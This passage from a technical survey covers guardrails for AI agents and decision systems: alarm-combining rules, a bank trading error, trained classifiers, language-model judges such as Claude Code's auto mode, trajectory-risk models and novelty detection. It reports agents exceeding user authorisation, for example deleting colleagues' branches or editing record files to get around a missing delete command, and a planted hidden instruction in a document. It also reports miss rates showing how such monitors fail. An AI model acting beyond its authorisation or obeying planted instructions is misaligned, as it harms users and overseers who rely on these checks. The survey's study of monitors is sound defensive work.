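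To prove the "if" part, suppose that τ is no greater than the smallest weight. When no alarm goes off, the sum is 0, which is below τ, so both rules pass the decision. When at least one alarm goes off, the sum is at least the smallest weight and so at least τ, and both rules stop the decision. For the "only if" part, suppose that τ is greater than some weight wⱼ. In the case where alarm j goes off alone, the sum is wⱼ, which is less than τ. The weighted rule passes the decision and the other rule stops it, so the two disagree. ∎

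In the vendor's example, the threshold would have to be 0.25 or lower. At that level the weights no longer affect any verdict, so the operator could drop them.

Zabolotnii also compared the rules on 174 file changes that he constructed for a coding agent, half of them harmful. The weighted rule with the vendor's numbers passed 80 of the 87 harmful changes, while "any alarm stops it" passed 7. After he improved one of the checks, "any alarm stops it" passed none, but he tested this on the same cases that had revealed the gap. That rule stopped 3 of the 87 harmless changes before the improvement and 2 after it. A weighted rule that he tuned with hindsight gave identical results. On cases that another company's model wrote without access to the checks, both rules missed the same harmful changes because none of the checks flagged them.

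The strict rule increases the number of false alarms. Suppose that each of three checks at the invented service wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless renewals, independently of the others. If any of the three can stop a renewal, they will stop about 296 harmless renewals a day, compared with about 100 for one check alone. The operator should therefore stop renewals automatically only for conditions that justify a stop on their own, such as a recorded allergy. Weaker signals can still help decide which cases a physician should look at first.

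Zabolotnii builds this distinction into a Runtime Assurance Contract, which specifies what an agent may do, which software components it may use, how it moves from one step to the next, who reviews its work, what evidence it must record, and which mandatory checks apply. Each mandatory check returns pass, fail or unknown. The agent may act only if every check returns pass, regardless of any other scores. In his example of an agent that prepares a medication order, the agent must refresh an out-of-date medication list, and a qualified clinician must then approve the order. The approval lapses if the order or the patient's context changes before the agent acts.

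These conditions require the guardrail to keep records. In 18 hand-written sequences, the full contract gave the intended result every time, while a version that checked only the current state did so in 12. In another test with 72 proposed actions, the contract did no better than a separately written program that kept equally full records and followed the same policy. The results support keeping and checking records, but they do not show that this particular contract makes deployed systems safer, because all the cases were synthetic.

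When any single alarm can stop a decision, the order of the checks does not affect the verdict, so the operator can run the cheapest first. Lupascu and Lupascu (2026), in *ElephantBroker*, describe their own system for AI agents, which works roughly this way, with fixed rules near the start and an optional language-model check at the end. Stopping at the first alarm saves money but leaves no record of what the later checks would have found.

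### How often simple rules fire

*Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (Chauhan and Pendyala, 2026) counts how often rules change an AI system's decisions. HAProxy is a program that spreads web requests over several servers. In the experiment, about a third of the servers returned errors on 5 per cent of requests. Every 10 seconds, a language model read the error counts and could change a server's share of the traffic or drain the server (send it no new requests).

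At each step, the guardrail's three rules let the model take at most three actions, drain at most one server, and change a server's traffic weight by at most 50 points on a 100-point scale. Across 224 runs with 15 models, the guardrail intervened in 194 of 11,889 steps, or 1.63 per cent. It trimmed a weight change in 120 of those steps, dropped extra drains in 62, and dropped actions beyond the third in 12.

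The firings were concentrated in a few models, with rates of 5.2 per cent for Qwen3.5 0.8B, 4.0 per cent for Qwen3 30B-A3B and 3.3 per cent for Qwen3.5 2B. Two of the more capable models, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B and Gemma 4 E4B, never triggered a rule. The smallest model, Granite 4.0 350M, never triggered one either, but it also never drained a server, so a low firing rate can also mean that a system is doing nothing useful. Rules fired more often when there were more servers, from 0.56 per cent of steps with three servers to 2.38 per cent with nine.

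On 62 occasions, the drain rule stopped a model from draining two or three servers in one step. Chauhan and Pendyala also argue that such plans would have caused the worst failures. This is an inference, because the rules were on in every run, leaving no run without them for comparison.

The limit of one drain per step also didn't prevent the worst result. In one run with three servers, clients received nearly eight times as many errors under Qwen3.5 2B as they would have with no controller. The drain rule never fired in any three-server run. Sending all the traffic to the one faulty server would only have tripled the errors, so there were probably times when no server was accepting requests. A model can drain all three servers in three steps without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the guardrail would need to set a minimum number of servers that must stay in use.

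### Citigroup's trading error of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a London trader at Citigroup Global Markets meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollar value. At about $7,684 a unit, this created a basket worth $444 billion. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

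The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the basket through the firm's systems:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Cancelled by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248bn |
| Sent on to the trading system | 291 | $196bn |
| Rejected on arrival | 7 | $7bn |
| Accepted for execution | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended during execution | 242 | $163bn |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |

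The order counts add up. The order values do too, except that $189 billion minus $163 billion is $26 billion, not $24.6 billion, and the discrepancy is slightly too large to be due to rounding.

Two hard blocks worked as intended, cancelling any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The remaining 291 orders, which averaged about $670 million each, passed both limits. The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The firm's New York desk had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, and the FCA concluded that a block of this kind would have stopped the whole trade. Another hard block limited order size relative to a share's normal daily trading, but it covered orders sent directly to exchanges and not those sent through the firm's trading algorithms, as these were.

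The trader dismissed the soft warnings in one click. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), a single pop-up window listed 711 messages, 65 of them hard blocks and 646 soft warnings. Only 18 lines were visible at a time, and the trader could override the soft warnings without scrolling. One soft warning covered baskets above $100 million, but a data feed was down, so the message read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" is the basket's total value). The same fault made the system use a price of −1, so the field the trader checked showed −58,000,000, close to the number the trader expected. A final confirmation window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

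The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, roughly 24 times what the trader had intended, and lost $48 million. One European share index fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the sale starting. The firm's rule for suspending trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage might have stopped more of the sales. But the firm had loosened that limit from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

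The order system cancelled the 58 orders that broke hard limits and let the trader send the rest. A rule that cancelled the whole basket whenever any order in it hit a hard block would also have prevented the sale. The firm's remedies included a $4 billion hard block on baskets and a cut in the single-order limit from $2 billion to $250 million.

Even the new basket limit would still allow a mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, 67 times what the trader intended. A consistency check could catch that error by comparing the basket with the client order it was meant to offset. The trader discovered the actual mistake through a similar comparison. At 09:07, 11 minutes after the sale began, the trader saw that the desk's position was $800 million short, not $1.075 billion long as expected. Monitoring staff had received 284 alerts about large orders by then but had not escalated them. The trader cancelled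 the sale at 09:10.

The choice of algorithm also reduced the losses, along with the suspensions and the cancellation. The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, which limited how much the firm could sell before someone noticed the error, whatever its cause.

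## Using a trained model to judge decisions

Many harmful decisions break no rule that anyone could have written in advance. For example, a user asks an AI agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a piece of software), and the agent deletes branches that colleagues are still using. Deleting a branch is often right, but whether it is right in this case depends on what the user meant. A trained model can consider evidence of what the user meant, but it makes mistakes that nobody can predict by inspecting it, so the operator has to measure how often it is wrong. The model may learn from labelled examples, compare each decision with a written policy, or predict where a series of actions will lead.

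### A classifier trained on labelled decisions

To build a classifier, the operator collects past decisions and labels each one harmful or harmless. A training program then adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model scores each new decision, and the guardrail flags those with scores that reach a threshold.

Examples of harmful decisions are usually scarce, and the operator may not know which past decisions were harmful, so developers often generate examples. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory did this in *Agent DoG* (2026), using lists of 8 sources of risk (such as hidden instructions in a web page), 14 ways for an agent to fail (such as acting without confirmation) and 10 kinds of harm (such as financial loss). For each example, a program picked one entry from each list, which allows 1,120 combinations, and language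 models wrote a complete run of an agent facing that risk. The agent noticed the danger and dealt with it in some runs but not in others. The researchers generated more than 100,000 runs, and automatic checks rejected about half of what the models wrote.

The researchers then trained small language models on these examples. On 500 new runs, half of them harmful, the most accurate model caught 95.6 per cent of the harmful runs, up from 52.8 per cent before training. Its precision was 90.5 per cent, which implies that it wrongly flagged 25 of the 250 harmless runs, or 10 per cent.

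Precision was high because half the test runs were harmful. At the same catch and false-alarm rates, a classifier in the invented service would flag about 19 harmful renewals and 998 harmless ones a day, a precision of under 2 per cent. AgentDoG also judged complete runs, so the test doesn't show whether it would have stopped the harmful action in time.

### How the list of risks shapes detection

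A classifier's ability to detect a risk depends heavily on whether its training examples cover that risk. LlamaGuard3-8B, a classifier that Meta trained to recognise harmful text, flagged only 6.8 per cent of the harmful runs in the same test, although every run it flagged was harmful. *Agent DoG* attributes such results partly to training on short conversations instead of long records of tool use.

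AgentDoG had an advantage in this test because the test runs were generated from the same list of risks, and by the same method, as its training examples. The test used tools absent from the training data, so it measured performance on unfamiliar tools but not on unfamiliar risks. Even for the listed risks, a version trained to name the risk correctly identified its source in 82 per cent of harmful runs, the kind of harm in 58 per cent and the type of failure in only 32 per cent.

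In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the data or the list of harms changes. They merged nine existing datasets into GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations and agent runs with 15 categories of harm. Their system, RouteGuard, uses one model to decide which of five domains, such as cybersecurity or agent safety, a conversation may involve, and sends it to a specialist classifier for each. If the model picks no domain, the system treats the conversation as safe, so a harm that fits none of the five could pass without a specialist examining it.

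Mo and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of catch rate and precision. The largest version of RouteGuard scored 91.5 per cent for recognising unsafe conversations from the sources it had trained on, but 66.3 per cent on two sources kept out of training. Its average score for identifying the category fell from 71.0 to 30.4 per cent. The list of categories was the same in both tests, so the drop came from a change in the conversations. A single fine-tuned LlamaGuard3-8B fell about as much when the task was only to tell safe from unsafe, from 90.5 to 66.1 per cent, so splitting the work among specialists did little to prevent the drop on that task.

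To simulate the arrival of new threats, Mo and colleagues also introduced the five domains one at a time. For each new domain they trained a new specialist, left the earlier ones unchanged and retrained the router on a 20 per cent sample of the data. RouteGuard kept more of its ability to identify categories than single models retrained on each new domain in turn. Each new specialist learned from labelled examples of its domain, so the experiment shows how an operator can extend the system to cover a risk after someone has described it. It does not measure how well the system detects that risk beforehand.

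### A language model that applies a written policy

An operator can also write the policy in ordinary language and have a language model, often called a judge, apply it. When the agent proposes an action, the guardrail gives the judge the policy, the user's request and the action. The judge decides whether the action complies with the policy and serves the request, and the guardrail allows or blocks it accordingly. The operator can start without labelled examples and change the policy by editing a sentence, but still needs labelled examples to measure how often the judge is wrong.

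Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes a service of this kind, which Google offers in preview on its Gemini platform. The judge checks a tool call against the company's rules and the user's request, and the call has to pass both checks. In Google's example, a finance team's agent can search files, send email and delete drafts. The team's only rule is that quarterly results may go only to company addresses before the earnings release, no matter who asks or how urgently. The judge allows the agent to email the results to the company's controller but not to an outside investor.

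The agent then reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in a folder. The judge blocks the deletion because the user did not ask for it and no policy allows it. Comparing an action with the user's request and the policies can stop an action that nobody thought to forbid, whatever caused the agent to propose it. It does not help when the user has asked for the harmful action, as when a patient requests a renewal of a drug that will injure her.

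Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, told users that the judge's verdicts may vary because it is a language model. She recommended a dry run, in which the service records verdicts without enforcing them, and advised companies to keep their other controls. The judge works from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so the company has to supply any fact that a policy depends on. For example, the judge cannot determine whether results are still secret if nobody has entered the earnings date. The service does not check streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them, so a company that turns on streaming could unintentionally leave its agent unchecked. Help Net Security gives no error rates for the service.

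### Error rates in Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published error rates for a similar judge in Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a model approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user does not have to. Edits to files inside the project and actions that only read information pass automatically. Most other actions, such as system commands and web requests, go to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, given written instructions. Anthropic calls this model a classifier.

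Those instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block, a few exceptions, and guidance on deciding what the user has authorised. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion. When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user.

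The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the outputs of its tools. An explanation might lead the judge to approve a bad action, and an output might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included the explanations and outputs, the judge did worse on a set of dangerous actions. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, the judge missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Under the chosen design, the judge cannot determine whether the agent found a name the user never mentioned, such as "job abc123", in a database or made it up, because it does not see the tool outputs.

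The judge works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it receives the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help exceeded what the user had authorised.

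| | False alarms on real calls | Misses on overeager actions | Misses on artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage caused both changes. It examines only the actions that the first stage flagged and can clear flags but not add them, so it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. It cleared about 810 of roughly 850 false alarms, or 95 per cent. It also cleared about 11 per cent of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught, which reduced the catch rate from 93.4 to 83 per cent.

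In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model treated this as consent to overwrite the branch's history. Checking for consent is a good way to clear false alarms, since users did ask for most of the harmless actions. But it leads to a miss when the model accepts something that resembles consent but does not cover the action.

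The trade would be worthwhile for many operators. If the same rates applied to the invented prescription service, the first stage alone would flag about 19 harmful and 848 harmless renewals a day, a precision of about 2 per cent. Both stages together would flag about 17 harmful and 40 harmless renewals a day, a precision of about 29 per cent.

### What 52 cases can establish

A miss rate of 17 per cent on 52 actions corresponds to 9 misses. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval contains every rate p that satisfies

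|9/52 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/52),

and runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. The true miss rate for actions of this kind could therefore be about half the published figure or nearly double it. The false-alarm rate is much more certain, because 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls give an interval of about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent.

The first stage's 6.6 per cent is harder to interpret. Three misses out of 52 would be 5.8 per cent and four would be 7.7 per cent, so the figure may be an average over several runs, though Anthropic does not explain it. The direction of the change is still clear, because the second stage cannot reduce misses.

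The interval also assumes that the 52 actions are a random sample of dangerous ones, but Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used its set of real overeager actions to tune the first stage, so the results may be worse on new cases.

Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement over letting the agent run without any checks. It says auto mode is arguably a regression for people who carefully review every action, and does not offer it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

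Anthropic has since changed the judge. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on the attacks then fell from 12 to 7 per cent, though Anthropic warns against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate on real traffic. In another study, which also tested human approvers, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted commands (89 per cent). Those commands were clearly dangerous, so the study provides little evidence about cases where the user's consent is in doubt. The announcement includes no new miss rate for overeager actions like the original 52.

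### An independent stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested cases of doubtful consent in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how clearly they were worded, how many items they could cover and how serious a mistake would be. Each test environment contained both items that the user had authorised the agent to change and similar items that were off limits. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covered one job but not a colleague's job with the same ticket number.

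The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81 per cent. The rate is per action rather than per request, since each of the 128 requests could lead to several actions.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions that passed | Authorised actions that auto mode blocked |
|---|---|---|
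| Checked by the judge (160) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits exempt from checking (93) | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All (253) | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Part of the result occurred because auto mode does not check edits to files inside the project. In these environments, such files recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting an object, it edited the record directly. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because users can review them through version control, but Ji and colleagues point out that this reason is weaker when the files control a working system.

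The rest of the result comes from the judge, which missed 70 per cent of the unauthorised actions it examined. Anthropic gives an example of what auto mode should block: an agent is asked to "cancel my job" and picks the job with the closest name. In the stress test's job-cancelling tasks, the judge examined 30 unauthorised actions and allowed 15.

The two test sets differ in ways that would explain much of the gap between 17 and 81 per cent. Anthropic used mistakes that someone had noticed agents making in ordinary work. Ji and colleagues wrote requests that made overreach easy and hard to spot, since an authorised target and a forbidden one might differ by a single letter. The judge also could not read the tool outputs that listed the items. Tasks that involved deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without them the miss rate would be 37 out of 58, or 64 per cent.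 Ji and colleagues say that their figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's and should not be taken as a measure of performance on real traffic.

The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Claude Opus labelled each action as authorised or not, using a fixed list of permitted targets, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions. According to the paper, reversing all six disputed labels would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

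Auto mode blocked more actions when the request involved production systems, where mistakes are more serious, but it was not much better at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones. The share of unauthorised actions it allowed fell from 88.1 to 74.7 per cent, while the share of authorised actions it blocked rose from 9.2 to 34.8 per cent. Overall, the agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 with no permission checks. Ji and colleagues ran each request only once per setting, so the difference of four tasks could be due to chance.

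### Predicting where a series of actions leads

A judge that considers each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared workspace and later create a public link to the workspace. Each step is routine, but together they publish a confidential document. The judge could catch this by reading the whole history before every action, but that becomes slower and more expensive as the history grows.

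Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, address this with a small model that keeps a running summary of what the agent has done. Before each action, it works as follows:

1. A language model converts the task, the agent's latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers.
2. A small neural network updates its fixed-size summary of the run and predicts what the summary will be after the action.
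3. From this prediction, it calculates one score for whether the action would cause harm immediately and another for whether the run is building towards harm.
4. The guardrail blocks the action if the immediate score is high enough. Otherwise it combines both kinds of evidence and holds the action if the combined score reaches a second threshold.

The combined score uses the immediate score p₁ and two averages of the build-up score, one that fades gradually over the whole run (p₂) and one over the most recent steps (p₃). With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the usual form of this rule, called a noisy-or, is

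S = 1 − (1 − w₁p₁)(1 − w₂p₂)(1 − w₃p₃).

If all the weights are 1 and the scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the combined score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.61. Several weak signals can therefore stop an action that none would stop alone.

The network first learns to predict what the agent will observe next. It then trains on runs in which people and a language model have marked the harmful steps. For the build-up score, a step d steps before the harm, within a set range, has a target value of exp(−(d − 1)/ρ), where ρ controls how fast the value falls. If ρ were 2, the three steps before the harm would have targets of 1, 0.61 and 0.37, counting back from the harm. The network thus learns to give a slightly higher score to finding an internal file if a leak often follows.

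This kind of prediction depends on the labelled examples. DreamGuard estimates whether the current run resembles earlier runs that ended in a harm someone had labelled. It does not work out an action's effects from knowledge of how the world operates. A similar model in the invented service could learn that a certain series of renewals leads to kidney failure only if its training records included the later hospital admissions.

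Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. On test runs from the same benchmark, it intervened in 96.3 per cent of harmful runs and 3.7 per cent of harmless ones. In the harmful runs, every intervention came before the first harmful step, by an average of 3.6 steps. TRACES, another system that tracks risk over time, caught the same share of harmful runs but raised false alarms in 33.3 per cent of harmless ones. The test was probably small, because all the published catch and false-alarm rates on this benchmark are multiples of 1/27. If DreamGuard raised one false alarm in 27 harmless runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its false-alarm rate is about 1 to 18 per cent.

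The results were weaker on three other benchmarks, which mostly contain immediate dangers. With the same thresholds, DreamGuard caught 74 to 77 per cent of harmful runs, with false-alarm rates of 9.8, 13.6 and 29.4 per cent. On one of these benchmarks, it acted before the first harmful step in only about a third of harmful runs. The thresholds were set to limit false alarms on harmless SafetyDrift runs, and that limit did not hold on different tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating the system with data from the operator's own setting.

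Lin and colleagues also tested DreamGuard with parts removed to see what each contributed. Without its running summary of earlier steps, DreamGuard caught every harmful run on one benchmark but also flagged 73.7 per cent of the harmless ones. In that test, the summary was useful mainly because it reduced false alarms. DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check, compared with about 6 seconds for GuardAgent, which relies on a large language model.

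### When the judge and the decision system make the same mistakes

A judge is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose the invented service's agent proposes its 20 harmful renewals because it misreads patients' records, and the judge misreads 5 per cent of all records. If the two models' errors are independent, the judge would misread about one of those 20 records. But if the judge is a similar model, it might misread 60 per cent of the records that the agent misread. It would miss 12 harmful renewals, even though its error rate across all records was 5 per cent.

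Language models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, two models choosing among them at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

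These studies did not test guardrails on proposed actions. The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the probability that a judge will miss an agent's mistake.

The stress test of auto mode used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the same model that Anthropic names as the judge. Ji and colleagues did not try a different judge, so their results do not show how many misses came from errors the agent and judge shared. But the main fault Anthropic describes, treating a vague request as consent, also leads agents to overreach. Hiding the agent's explanations from the judge prevents the agent from persuading it, but the judge can still misinterpret the user's request in the same way as the agent.

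Shared errors can affect the tests as well as the judge. For GuardZoo, Mo and colleagues accepted a label without human review whenever models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all agreed on it, which happened for 20,133 of the 32,460 samples. If all three models made the same mistake, a guardrail that gave the correct answer would be marked wrong. The AgentDoG researchers checked for this problem in their 500 test runs. Four models agreed on whether the run was safe in 273 of them, and people reviewed about 55 of those. The reviewers confirmed every label, but with a sample that small, the true rate of shared errors could still be as high as about 5 per cent.

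Choosing a judge from another company may help, but the findings of Kim and colleagues suggest that the two models' errors still won't be independent. A fixed rule that checks the source data itself, such as the laboratory's kidney-test result, is a more direct remedy because it doesn't depend on either model's reading of the record.

An operator can also test the judge on the decision system's own past mistakes, because the miss rate on those cases already reflects any errors the judge shares with the system. Anthropic ran this kind of test on 52 overeager actions, and the judge missed 17 per cent of them, compared with 5.7 per cent of the artificial data leaks.

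## Detecting cases unlike those seen before

A classifier has to assign every case to one of the categories it learned, so it treats a new kind of case as one of the old kinds, sometimes with high confidence. *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World* (Creighton, 2018) describes Thomas Dietterich's proposed remedy, a novelty detector that scores each case. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm and takes a safety action that its designers chose in advance, such as slowing a car and pulling off the road.

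The invented prescription service could hold a renewal with a high score until a physician has looked at it, provided the patient has enough tablets left. The physician would also need to know what is unusual about the case, which some detectors can show. In *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, models that had learned what typical scans look like located the anomalies that had made a liver-outlining program fail.

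### Three ways to score a case

The simplest score uses the decision model's confidence. If p(k | x) is the probability the model assigns to label k for case x, the score is 1 − maxₖ p(k | x). If the highest probability is 0.55, the score is 0.45, and if it is 0.99, the score is 0.01.

Another score measures how far the case lies from the reference data. The usual measure, the Mahalanobis distance, allows for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose that the invented service's patients on a certain drug weigh 75 kg on average and take 100 mg, with standard deviations of 15 kg and 20 mg. Heavier patients get larger doses, and the correlation ρ is 0.8. If z₁ and z₂ are a patient's weight and dose in standard deviations from the average, the squared distance is

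d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²).

A 105 kg patient on 140 mg is two standard deviations above average in both weight and dose, which gives d² = 4.4. A 45 kg patient on the same dose is just as far from average in each, but d² is 40 because a small patient on a large dose is a rare combination. Separate limits on weight and dose would treat the two patients alike.

Detectors for images and text usually calculate this distance using features a neural network has learned. The remaining approach is to train a generative model that estimates the probability density of possible cases, and to flag cases where the estimate is low.

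### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that none of these scores measures whether a case comes from a new source. Confidence measures how strongly the model favours one known label over the others. In their tests of 14 image models, with the threshold set to pass 95 per cent of familiar images, confidence-based scores also passed more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images on average. These scores can also wrongly flag familiar images as new, because a photograph that shows several objects gets low confidence too.

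Distance-based detection fails when the network has not learned the features that separate new cases from old ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The detector rated a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 53.7 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. The training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. If the invented service took its features from a model that predicts whether patients will collect their tablets, those features might not reflect pregnancy, and the detector could rate a pregnant patient as ordinary.

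Using only the most relevant features improved the distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for detecting one set of new images made detection worse on other sets, so an operator would need to know in advance what kind of new images would appear to choose the right features.

Density estimates can also fail badly. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) discuss models trained on pictures of clothing that assigned higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothing. They attribute this to estimation error, because an accurate model of clothing pictures should give digits a probability of zero.

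Li and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental, because a case can have a low density under the familiar source without being likely to come from another one. In their example, familiar cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and new cases one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar cases flags values far from 0 in either direction, and ranks a new case as more unusual than a familiar one about 86 per cent of the time. A badly wrong model, which places the familiar cases far below 0, in effect flags only high values, and ranks the new case as more unusual about 92 per cent of the time. But the example depends on the two sources overlapping. Zhang and colleagues show that a perfect density model would completely separate sources that do not overlap.

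A model can be given an "anything else" category and trained on examples of it, but it may still miss new cases that look more like the known categories than like those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples. It then recognised bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Detection improved only slowly as models grew larger. Even with the largest model, trained on internet-scale data, a detector trained on the unfamiliar images themselves had an error of more than 5 per cent on a hard test.

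### Open category detection

Even a poor score can support a guarantee about how many new cases a detector catches. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a survey of freshwater insects. A program knows some species and labels every other insect as one of them. The scientists want an alarm for, say, 95 per cent of insects from new species. They have a clean sample of only known species and an unlabelled mixed sample in which a share α of the insects belongs to new species.

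A detector scores every insect. Let F_clean(x) be the share of the clean sample that scores x or less, and define F_mixed(x) and F_new(x) in the same way. The mixed sample is a blend of known and new species, so

F_mixed(x) = (1 − α)F_clean(x) + αF_new(x).

Rearranging gives

F_new(x) = (F_mixed(x) − (1 − α)F_clean(x))/α.

F_new(x) is the share of new insects that the detector misses when the threshold is x. The method uses the highest threshold that keeps this share at or below 5 per cent, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

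Suppose 5 per cent of the invented service's renewals are of new kinds. At a score of 60, F_clean is 97 per cent and F_mixed is 92.4 per cent. Then F_new = (0.924 − 0.95 × 0.97)/0.05 = 0.05, so a threshold of 60 catches 95 per cent of the new kinds. Each day the service would flag 475 of the 500 new renewals and 285 of the 9,500 familiar ones. The method does not estimate how many of these 760 would harm a patient.

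Liu and colleagues' guarantee holds even with a poor detector, so long as new kinds of case tend to score higher than familiar ones, but a poor detector raises more false alarms. False-alarm rates ranged from 3.6 to 26.9 per cent on six benchmark datasets, with a detection target of 95 per cent.

The guarantee needs a lot of data because dividing by α magnifies sampling errors. If F_mixed came out at 92.9 per cent instead of 92.4, the formula would put the share of missed cases at 15 per cent instead of 5. To stay within a margin ε of the target miss rate with probability 1 − δ, each sample must contain more than

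n = ½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

cases. With α, ε and δ all at 5 per cent, that is about 1.3 million renewals, or 133 days of the service's traffic, to guarantee a catch rate of 90 per cent. If α were 1 per cent, it would take more than nine years. In practice the method can work with much less. In a simulation with 10,000 cases in each sample, 5 per cent new kinds and a target of 98 per cent, it caught 96.5 per cent on average.

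### When α is wrong or the new kinds change

If the operator sets α too low, the detector misses more cases than it should. Suppose the invented service sets α at 4 per cent when the true share is 5 per cent. At a score of 70, F_clean is 98.5 per cent and F_mixed is 94.76 per cent. The formula gives a miss rate of 5 per cent, so the service raises its threshold to 70. The same formula with the correct α gives a miss rate of 23.7 per cent.

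The guarantee still holds if α is set too high, but the false alarms can become unmanageable. If a pharmacist inspected 1,000 random renewals and found 50 of new kinds, the true share would probably be between 3.8 and 6.5 per cent, so the safe choice for α would be 6.5 per cent. If the true share is 5 per cent, the formula then returns 0.77F_new + 0.23F_clean, because it counts some familiar renewals as new. To bring this result down to 0.05, F_clean has to fall to about 0.22, which means the threshold flags at least 78 per cent of the familiar renewals, or some 7,400 a day.

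Liu and colleagues found the same sensitivity on their benchmarks. Overstating α by at most one percentage point increased the catch rate by 1 to 5 points and the false-alarm rate by 1 to 33.6 points. They had no method that guarantees a tight upper bound on α.

The guarantee still holds if the share of new kinds changes later, but the kinds themselves must stay the same. Suppose half of the new renewals now come from a kind whose scores look like those of familiar renewals. The service would catch 3 per cent of that half and 95 per cent of the other, or 49 per cent overall. Liu and colleagues say that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose new kinds that score low. The guarantee also doesn't cover a kind that first appears next month, unless its scores happen to resemble those of the new kinds already in the mixed sample.

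### No detector works against every novelty

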